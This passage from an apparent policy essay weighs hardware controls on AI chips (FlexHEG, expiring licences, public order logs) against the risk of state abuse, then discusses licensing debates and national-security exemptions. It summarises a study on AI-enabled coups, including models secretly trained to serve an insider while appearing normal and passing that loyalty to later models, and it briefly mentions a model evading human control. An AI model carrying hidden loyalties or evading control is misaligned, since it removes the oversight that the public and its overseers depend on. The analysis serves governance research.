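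Petrie and colleagues now think important parts of the original version are infeasible, at least at first. A chip can't detect malicious intent, such as whether someone using it to search for flaws in a computer system plans to repair them or exploit them. No one could trust a new device completely, so inspectors would have to examine some chips in person, which would require a list of owners and locations. A ban on secret reporting functions would also require programmers to define "reporting" so exactly that a machine could recognise it in any future update. They would have to get the definition right the first time, because the layer of firmware that enforced it could never change.

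#### Who consents to an update

FlexHEG protects owners best if they can refuse updates. Petrie and Aarne think voluntary updates are enough when the chip only provides evidence, because the evidence shows which version of the rules it refers to. A regulator can then decide whether to accept an old version.

A chip that is supposed to enforce rules can't rely on voluntary updates, because a reckless owner wouldn't install a stricter one. The proposed remedy is to block any chip that has gone too long without an update, perhaps three months. This works like an expiring licence, so whoever signs the updates can stop the chips by not signing. The updates could arrive on a memory stick or over a one-way cable, so the chip would never need to send anything out, but its owner would still depend on the signers.

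Petrie and colleagues conclude that the best way to keep the spirit of the original is to use chips to prove things and never force updates on them. Owners could also make binding commitments by locking their own chips into a rule for a fixed time, in a way others could check. For example, two rival developers might each agree to limit the size of their training runs if the other did the same. Neither design gives officials a new way to stop a company, or can stop a developer who declines to make the promise.

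#### An inspectable design

Both FlexHEG papers propose making the guarantee processor's design public. Outsiders could then read the code and take apart randomly chosen chips to check that they match the published design. This would have been useful in the dispute over Nvidia's H20, when the company couldn't prove that its chip lacked a back door. Publishing the design would also help attackers look for weaknesses. Because manufacturers would resist publishing the rest of the chip's design, Petrie and Aarne suggest keeping the guarantee processor in a separate block that a company can open to inspection without revealing its other secrets.

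FlexHEG is much less mature than k-of-n approval. Petrie and Aarne thought an outside project costing $10 million to $100 million might produce a usable system in two to four years if it fitted easily into existing machines. If manufacturers had to build it into new chips, they estimated 3.7 to 7.9 years before those chips replaced the old ones at the frontier. They hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, which now looks unrealistic. Ansari points out that a single guarantee processor is a single point of failure, and that nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* found that experts disagree about how hard it would be to build hardware strong enough for rival states to rely on. The most optimistic thought it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic thought it was impossible.

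### Proving a claim without showing the work

A developer could satisfy a regulator by proving one fact about its work and keeping everything else secret. In the FlexHEG design, each chip issues a signed receipt for what it has done. If three chips contribute to a model, their guarantee processors add up the operations on the three receipts and issue a new one showing only that the model took fewer than 10^26 operations. The regulator checks the signature without seeing the exact total, the data or the training method.

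Adding up operations across chips can count some of them twice. If one chip does 2,000 operations and passes the result to a second, which does 1,000 more and sends it back, a simple counter would record 5,000 instead of 3,000. The receipts therefore have to list each chip's contribution separately. Petrie and Aarne calculate that a list covering a million chips would take up only about 30 megabytes.

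Receipts can also help an owner prove that it hasn't carried out a large training run. At the speed assumed earlier, 40,000 chips could do about 1.2 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. Their owner could rule out a run of 10^26 operations in that time by showing that about a fifth of the capacity went to other work. An owner might evade this check by continuing an older run, loading the half-trained model as if it were ordinary data. To slow this, Petrie and Aarne suggest delaying unexplained data by three months. If chips also halted at 10^26 operations, a developer who restarted repeatedly would need at least 30 months to reach 10^27.

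With this kind of proof, an official would learn that a developer had obeyed the rules but not when its next model would be ready, so the registry could not be used as a target list. The protection disappears if the official can choose the questions, because ten yes-or-no answers about whether a number is above or below some value can place it in one of 1,024 equal ranges. A law that relied on such proofs would have to fix the permitted questions in advance.

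Regulators using this method could not notice a danger that nobody had thought to ask about. They also couldn't use it for claims that no one can define precisely, such as that a model is "safe". As a compromise, Petrie and Aarne suggest that chips keep detailed logs on site, like an aircraft's black box, and that investigators open them only after an incident. Regulators could also receive the logs after a delay, when the secrets in them had lost most of their value.

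Cruder methods are available sooner. Ansari cites software that identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, though nobody has systematically tested it against people trying to fool it. If its error rate were the same for training and other jobs, it would wrongly flag 50 of every 1,000 jobs that weren't AI training. The owner of a flagged job might have to reveal what the job was doing to prove it wasn't training, and the false alarms would give officials many excuses to inspect a company.

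Developers can already prove some things about a model without revealing it. Recent chips offer "confidential computing", which keeps data encrypted while the chip works on it and lets the chip prove what software it is running. Researchers have used this to test a model without showing the model to the tester or the test to the developer. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that confidential computing probably isn't secure against every state. Treaties would most need proof of how a developer trained a model, but Ansari considers this among the least mature mechanisms.

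Reporting needs less protection against tampering than enforcement does. Petrie and Aarne say that an enclosure that shows signs of tampering is enough for honest reporting, whereas a chip that enforces future rules must disable itself before an attacker gets in. Ansari also recommends visible signs of tampering as the standard, comparing them to the seals that nuclear inspectors use. Reporting designs, which give governments the least power over developers, may therefore be the first to work.

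### A public log of every order

An official can deny having issued a secret order, or issue it to one company and not another. Engineers could prevent this by building chips that obey an order only if it comes with proof that it is in a public log. Each entry in the log would contain a fingerprint of the one before, so an altered entry would no longer match the fingerprint in the next. Buterin similarly suggests requiring proof that his weekly signatures had appeared on a blockchain.

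Chips must be designed to obey an order only if it appears in the log. Petrie and Aarne observe that a keyholder's signature easily proves that it signed something, but that proving it didn't sign something else is hard. That would take evidence from every device that holds a copy of its key. If chips ignored unlogged orders, a secretly signed order would have no effect, and nobody would need to prove that none existed.

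A log of stop orders wouldn't show that an official had let a licence expire, so the log would have to list every licence issued. A developer with 60,000 chips on staggered 30-day licences should see about 2,000 new entries a day, and a sudden gap would be evidence for a judge. The entries would have to use code numbers, or the log would become a public compute registry.

Publishing orders also warns smugglers, who might move the rest of their chips after seeing that officials had identified one batch. Officials could publish only a fingerprint of the order at first and the full text 30 days later, which would preserve the evidence but delay public scrutiny. The logging technology is mature, since major web browsers already require most websites' security certificates to appear in public logs. However, no AI chip is known to use it this way, and it would not record an official's phone call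 to a cloud company.

### When a chip loses contact

A chip that depends on outside messages needs a rule for what to do when they stop. If it runs until it receives a stop order, honest owners can keep using it when the issuer sends nothing, but so can smugglers who disconnect it. If it needs a licence that expires, disconnecting it doesn't help smugglers, but honest owners lose the use of it when the issuer sends no renewal. Petrie and colleagues consider an expiring licence the only reliable remote off switch.

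Under several proposals, a chip would stop working unless an outside party let it continue. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would give each chip a budget of operations, after which it would shut down or slow severely until a regulator renewed the budget. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that governments could require new chips to prove their location in order to function. Whoever ran the servers that checked locations could then disable a chip by not answering it. To prevent this, Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips could contact the servers anonymously, so that an official couldn't tell which chip to ignore, and could accept answers from servers in several countries.

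A compromise is to let a chip that loses contact fall back on a limited set of permitted uses, which Petrie and colleagues compare to a bill of rights. The rules might allow small groups of chips to do anything, and larger groups to run only models that the authorities had already approved. If the limit were 64 chips, a group that size would need about 124 years to reach 10^26 operations, but it could probably run a copy of a finished model, which by the 2024 estimate took a few dozen chips. A developer whose licences had lapsed could therefore keep serving its customers but couldn't train its next model. This means an official couldn't take a chatbot offline before an election by withholding licences.

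That protection would also cover a finished model that turned out to be dangerous. The fallback rules would be nearly impossible to correct, because an owner who benefited from a mistake in them could refuse the update. A generous fallback has little downside if legislators worry more about the training of new models, but they would need a complete stop if they worry more about a model already in use. *The Closing Window* presents its location requirement as an option for the next generation of chips. The fallback is still a sketch, and its designers call it technically very challenging.

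### What cryptography cannot stop

A signature proves that someone used a key, but not that they did so freely. If an order needs signatures from three of five keyholders and police coerce three of them, the chips will still accept it. Keyholders in other countries are harder to coerce, but the United States could sanction them, as it did judges of the International Criminal Court.

A government can also go to the manufacturer. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that the United States could use the Defense Production Act to make Nvidia prioritize a contract for designing verification hardware. A government with other aims could try to use the same power to get chips with a different list of signers, or with no guarantee processor. Petrie and colleagues accept that any state able to make chips could gradually leave an international scheme this way.

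They think states would often have reasons to stay in an agreement. In their simple model, an agreement holds if a state that cheats has no more than a 75% chance of winning the race, each side sees at least a 10% chance of catastrophe without an agreement, and neither thinks victory would be vastly better than the existing balance of power. The model concerns rival states that watch each other, but a government that coerces one of its own companies may face no rival with a reason to object.

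A government also doesn't need a signature to stop a data centre, because it can cut off the electricity. If it wants to use the chips instead, it can seize the building. The sealed enclosures would protect their keys from anyone who tried to open them, but soldiers could leave them closed and order the staff to keep working. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests neutral data centres that several parties build and guard together. This would at least put other countries' guards on site, but the building would still be on some state's territory.

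A chip in a seized building would pass its location check, because it hadn't moved. Its licence would still be valid, and its receipts would accurately record how many operations it had done for whoever seized the building.

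## How much the tools add to powers a state already has

On one view, AI safety controls add little to the danger of state coercion, because any state can already arrest executives, requisition equipment, blacklist companies and send soldiers to shut down a data centre. The opposing view is that officials seldom use these powers because they are slow, clumsy, expensive and hard to hide, and that officials could routinely use a control without those drawbacks. Legislators need to know which view is closer to the truth, since they should count against a new control only the harm that officials could not have done without it.

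### What American officials can already do

Officials have many powers over an AI developer besides the ones they used against Anthropic in 2026. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the Federal Trade Commission can demand confidential business information for an industry study without accusing a company of anything. In some settlements, the commission has made companies delete models built with illegally collected data. The president can put safety conditions into federal contracts, and the institute thinks he could probably bar contractors from dealing with companies that reject those conditions.

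Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934, an obscure clause, might go furthest of the existing US powers. In a war or national emergency, it lets the president close or take over certain devices that emit electromagnetic radiation, and the definition arguably covers most computers in a data centre. No president has used the clause, and courts might not accept that reading.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, commenting on the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, points out that the federal government can hurt a company without mentioning AI, because it controls permits for the new power generation that data centres need. Leicht suggests spending an afternoon reading the export rules and the Defense Production Act to work out how quickly a president could turn a private AI company into something close to a government body. He doesn't give an answer, but he clearly expects it to be alarming.

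Yet presidents leave many of these powers unused. During the COVID-19 pandemic, officials used the Defense Production Act to get masks and ventilators sooner, but the Biden administration never used the Act's broader power to allocate scarce goods. The institute thinks that power may have gone unused for so long partly because of doubts about how far it legitimately extends. Presidents can also be deterred from using a legal power by the risk of lawsuits, opposition in Congress or losing the cooperation of companies whose help the government needs.

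### Speed, precision, secrecy and cost

| | Existing powers | New tools |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | An export control letter can take effect the day it arrives | A stop order could reach connected chips within minutes, but a withheld licence might take weeks |
| Precision | Orders often hit bystanders | Officials could stop one owner's chips or one customer's account |
| Secrecy | The company knows, and a raid or shutdown soon becomes public | A late renewal can look like a technical fault or a backlog |
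| Cost | Officials need police, lawyers or the company's own staff | A few people could act once the system exists |

The new tools add less to a state's speed than to its other powers. In August 2022 the Commerce Department restricted Nvidia's sales of certain chips to China and Russia with a letter that took effect immediately, and the June 2026 order stopped Anthropic's models just as quickly. Chips with staggered 30-day licences would have kept running for an average of 15 days after renewals stopped. A stop order sent directly to the chips would be faster than a letter mainly if the company refused to obey.

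The ability to target a single customer matters more. The June order formally applied to foreigners but cut off every customer, which made it conspicuous. An official who could disable one company's chips or suspend one newspaper's account would anger far fewer people. The same ability would help an honest official stop a dangerous customer without cutting off the model for hospitals and banks.

Secrecy and cost both depend on how many people have to cooperate. Suppose an improper order needs 20 people to carry it out, including police officers, lawyers and engineers, and each has a 5% chance of refusing or telling a journalist. The chance that all 20 quietly comply is

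0.95^20 ≈ 36%.

If a chip licensing office needs only three people to skip a renewal, the chance is

0.95^3 ≈ 86%.

These figures are invented, and the gap would be narrower because colleagues tend to behave alike. But the calculation shows why a government with plenty of legal power might still want a tool that requires fewer people.

The tools add most where a government has no police. American officials can refuse to sell more chips to a data centre in Malaysia, or put sanctions on its owner, but they can't enter the building. Remote disabling would let them stop chips that had already left the country. That is the main reason for wanting it, but it also means the US government would gain much more new power over foreign developers than over American ones, whom it can already reach in other ways.

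### Building the tools with safeguards

People who accept that the tools add something still disagree about whether to build them. One argument in favour draws on the claim by the Kill Switch Act's sponsors that officials will act in an emergency with or without a proper law. If a model were helping someone make a pathogen and the government had no narrow way to stop it, officials might seize a data centre or cut off its electricity. A legislature that acts before an emergency can require a judge's approval, public logs and several keyholders, and is likely to write a better law than one that waits. Leicht cites the PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed hastily after the attacks of September 2001, as an example of late legislation that gave the executive more power.

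Fisher writes in *Liberty by Design* that Americans should assume they will one day elect a would-be tyrant, and should design institutions that would let democracy survive one. Some people who want to restrict AI also worry about concentrated power. *Keep The Future Human*, an essay against building artificial general intelligence, calls it "a real concern" and discusses how to reduce it without giving up safety.

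A later government can remove a safeguard much more easily than an earlier one could have built the tool. Congress could repeal a requirement for a judge's signature in a single vote, and millions of chips that obey remote commands would still be in place. Patel argues similarly that once the technical capacity for mass surveillance exists, only the political expectation that governments won't use it restrains them. Divided keys are harder to remove than a legal rule, but whoever controls the firmware could eventually replace them.

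### Not building them

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, argues that concentrated control is the larger danger. He was replying to *Frontier AI Regulation*, the 2023 paper that discussed licensing. He argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model is harmless, any more than a manufacturer can guarantee that a pen or a computer is, so the only way to prevent misuse is to keep the full model from the public and offer a restricted service instead.

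People inside the company would still have the full model. If AI became extremely powerful, they would have an enormous advantage over everyone else. Anyone who wanted power would try to join them, steal the model file or get a job in the government department that oversaw them. A licensing board would decide who could build the technology, which would make the board "potentially the most powerful group in the world".

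Howard argues that if AI stops improving before it becomes extremely dangerous, licensing will have been unnecessary and mildly harmful. If AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, licensing will have given control of it to very few people. Licensing would therefore, he argues, do the most damage in the situation for which its supporters want it. He prefers to regulate risky uses, hold people liable for harm, require disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and secure dangerous equipment such as machines that print DNA. He would also let developers publish powerful models, so that many more people could work on defences.

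*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) draws a similar lesson from the history of technology, arguing that the greatest risks came from the people who controlled it.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) argue in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that malicious developers can ignore a licensing law. The government would therefore have to watch data centres, and would have to watch more of them as training became cheaper. They note that the cost of training an image-recognition system to a given standard fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 15 months. At that rate, the cost of training a $100 million language model would fall to $1 million in about eight and a half years. They give Falcon as an example of a capable model that was already cheap to train. It took 384 chips and 60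 days, which comes to between $0.8 million and $2.3 million at the rental prices they cite. They estimate less than $1 million because large customers get discounts.

They conclude that licensing would gain a few years at most, and only by giving governments "extraordinary powers". A handful of companies would supply everyone's models, so a flaw in one model could expose thousands of apps, and every employer using the same model could reject the same applicant. The companies would also gain influence over which opinions people considered acceptable. An official who wanted to shape public opinion could press a few licensed companies much more easily than hundreds of independent ones.

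A licensing law that nobody can enforce could still concentrate the industry if honest companies obeyed it and others ignored it. But only a few companies can afford to build frontier models anyway, so a licence that applied only to them would add less concentration than Kapoor and Narayanan feared.

The Hugging Face breach has also weakened Howard's argument that developing a model can't be harmful because models do nothing until somebody uses them. The breach began in an internal test and involved an unreleased model. Howard could fairly reply that a test is a use, but regulating use would then mean regulating what happens inside a developer's laboratory. His confidence in open defence is also more convincing for software than for biology, because programmers can sometimes fix a flaw within hours, while a new vaccine takes months to make and distribute.

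### Building only the tools that inform

A third group would let the government learn about dangerous models but not block them. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) recommends reports of harmful incidents, together with outside audits that the government oversees. Officials could then discover risks and check companies' claims without hiring a huge staff. Leicht mentions the National Transportation Safety Board as a model. The board investigates plane crashes and can compel people to produce evidence, but it has no direct power to regulate airlines.

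This position is attractive because mistakes usually do less harm. A company can keep selling its model if officials wrongly investigate it, but not if they wrongly shut it down. The government could still stop a real danger, but it would have to arrest the person responsible or persuade a judge to issue an order. Howard favours rules on disclosure, so he is closer to this group than his attack on licensing suggests.

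Information can still help an official choose a target, as with a compute registry. One remedy is to publish it. Narayanan and Kapoor called in June 2023 for companies that offer generative AI to publish transparency reports. A published report gives officials no advantage over journalists or rival parties, and outsiders can see whether officials reacted to one company's report and ignored another's. But a public report can't include details that would help an attacker or a competitor, so the most useful information about a dangerous model would probably remain secret.

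The harder problem is that officials who know about a danger but have no tool designed to stop it may use other powers, as they did with export law in June 2026. A government whose safety tools only provided information would keep all its older powers, and each frightening report would give it a reason to use them. Such tools are therefore safest when the law also provides a fast and fair way to go to court.

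### When a company is the threat

Refusing to give governments new tools would leave some dangers, including that a company itself might seize power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, examines how a few people could use advanced AI to take over a country, even an established democracy. Today, anyone trying to seize power needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running. If AI systems could do those jobs, ordinary people's refusal to cooperate would no longer be much protection.

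Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three routes:

- **Open loyalty.** A head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally, even when his orders are illegal.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone inside a company trains its models to serve that person while appearing normal. The models help to build later ones and pass the loyalty on, until armed forces and ministries depend on systems that somebody else controls.
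- **Exclusive access.** The leaders of a company or a government project keep the strongest model for themselves and use it to plan, hack into other systems and design weapons faster than anyone else can respond.

Nobody has attempted such a coup, and all three routes assume AI that can replace people in armies and governments on a large scale. They are careful scenarios, with no evidence of how often such coups would happen. But company leaders could take the second and third routes without holding public office, so the study recommends that outsiders oversee them. Its proposals include audits for hidden loyalties, strong internal security, and sharing powerful capabilities among several independent groups.

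To restrain governments too, the study recommends that armed forces buy AI from several suppliers, that no single person command enough military AI to stage a coup, and that both the executive and the legislature have technical experts. It advises against putting all frontier AI development into one project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks.

These proposals complicate Howard's choice between regulation and freedom. He also fears people inside the companies, but nobody can find a hidden loyalty in a model without inspecting the model and its training. Such an inspection would help protect the public from a company, but it would also show officials the company's secrets. By this reasoning, a licence is more dangerous, because an official who refused every developer but one would create the exclusive access that the study warns about. A president could achieve a similar effect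 by using a power to shut models down on everyone's systems except his own.

### Rules that spare the state's own projects

Governments often exempt their armed forces and intelligence agencies from the rules they impose on companies. The FRONTIER Act, for instance, excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. Such an exemption can let a government laboratory overtake private developers. Suppose a military laboratory is a year behind the best company, and a safety law stops private developers from training stronger models for two years. If the laboratory kept up its previous pace, it would finish the period a year ahead, and outsiders might not know.

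The American military currently buys its frontier models from private developers, so a pause on those developers would also slow the military down. An exemption that covered contractors could change that. Officials could offer a company freedom from the rules in return for working on a secret government project, and a company that refused would have to stay behind its rivals. The law would then give the government leverage even if officials enforced it honestly.

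The EU's AI Act contains an exemption of this kind. As adopted in 2024, the Act doesn't apply to AI systems sold or used "exclusively" for the armed forces, defence or national security, whatever kind of organisation is involved, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*. The Act's *Recital 24* confirms that this includes private entities and bases the exemption partly on the Treaty on European Union, which leaves national security to the member states.

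The word "exclusively" narrows the exemption. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) explains that a system which also serves the police has to comply with the Act, so a supplier to both police and intelligence agencies might need two versions. European data protection law still applies to personal data that private companies collected. The exemption covers AI systems but doesn't mention the general-purpose models inside them, so a developer that sells its model commercially must still meet the Act's duties even if an army also uses the model.

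The exemption may also conflict with earlier rulings of the EU's Court of Justice. In 2020 the court held that governments could rely on national security to escape EU law only for activities they carried out entirely by themselves. EU law still applied when they imposed duties on private companies. Verfassungsblog argues that the court could therefore narrow the exemption, but somebody would first have to bring a case.

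Until then, governments have some room to stretch the term. EDRi's *The AI Act isn’t enough* (2025) warns that the line between national security and ordinary policing is often blurred. In 2025 Hungary criminalised taking part in Pride events and deployed facial recognition against protesters, which may have broken the Act. Its conduct is evidence that a government could be tempted to use the exemption as cover. Tech Policy Press' *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* reported that Hungary had not invoked the exemption but could easily do so.

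The dangers said to require rules for companies, such as a model evading human control, also exist in military projects. These projects need some secrecy, and a civilian inspector's report could help an enemy. That is a reason to use inspectors with security clearances who report to a legislative committee, rather than to have no inspection.

### A test for a new tool

Legislators could apply a simple test. Let B be the harm from malicious or reckless AI that a tool is expected to prevent, p the chance that a government abuses the tool during its lifetime, and A the harm such a government could do with the tool beyond what it could do anyway. The tool is worth building if

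B > p × A.

The chance of abuse grows with time. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that an abusive government comes to power, and that it would certainly use the tool. The chance of abuse over 20 years is

1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 33%,

and over five years it is

1 − 0.98^5 ≈ 10%.

Suppose the tool would prevent $500 billion of expected harm, nearly all of it in the first five years, because cheaper training would later let people get around it. Suppose also that an abusive government could do $4 trillion of harm with the tool. The table shows how much expected harm the tool would add, depending on how much of that $4 trillion the government could have done with its existing powers.

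| Share of the harm possible without the tool | Expected added harm over 5 years | Expected added harm over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | $384 billion | $1,330 billion |
| Half | $192 billion | $665 billion |
| Nine-tenths | $38 billion | $133 billion |

The tool passes the test even over 20 years if existing powers already allow nine-tenths of the harm, but if they allow half or less, it passes only if it really disappears after five years. The dispute over existing powers therefore matters in practice, because its answer determines A.

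An expiry date helps here only because the benefit comes early. If the tool prevented the same amount of harm every year, ending it after five years would give up about three-quarters of the benefit to avoid a little over two-thirds of the risk, a slightly bad trade. An expiry date would still make sense if legislators expected to learn something in those five years that would help them decide whether to continue.

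Nobody can yet estimate most of the inputs. Carpenter (2024), examining whether an approval system like the FDA's for medicines would suit frontier AI, describes the harms as a case of "Knightian uncertainty", meaning that people don't know enough to give the possible outcomes probabilities. That uncertainty applies to B. The value of p is not much better known. Political scientists can count how often democracies have failed, but those counts are weak evidence about a government equipped with advanced AI. The tool might also raise p, by attracting people who want to misuse it or by helping an abusive government stay in power. And estimating A requires putting a value on a loss of political freedom that may last for generations.

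Small errors in these inputs can reverse the answer. In the example where existing powers allow half the harm, the tool fails over a 20-year period if the yearly chance of an abusive government is 2%, but passes if it is 1%. No forecaster can reliably tell a 1% chance from a 2% chance. Legislators can more easily compare two designs for the same job. If both would prevent about the same harm, the one that gives officials less new power is better whether the yearly chance is 1%, 2% or 10%.
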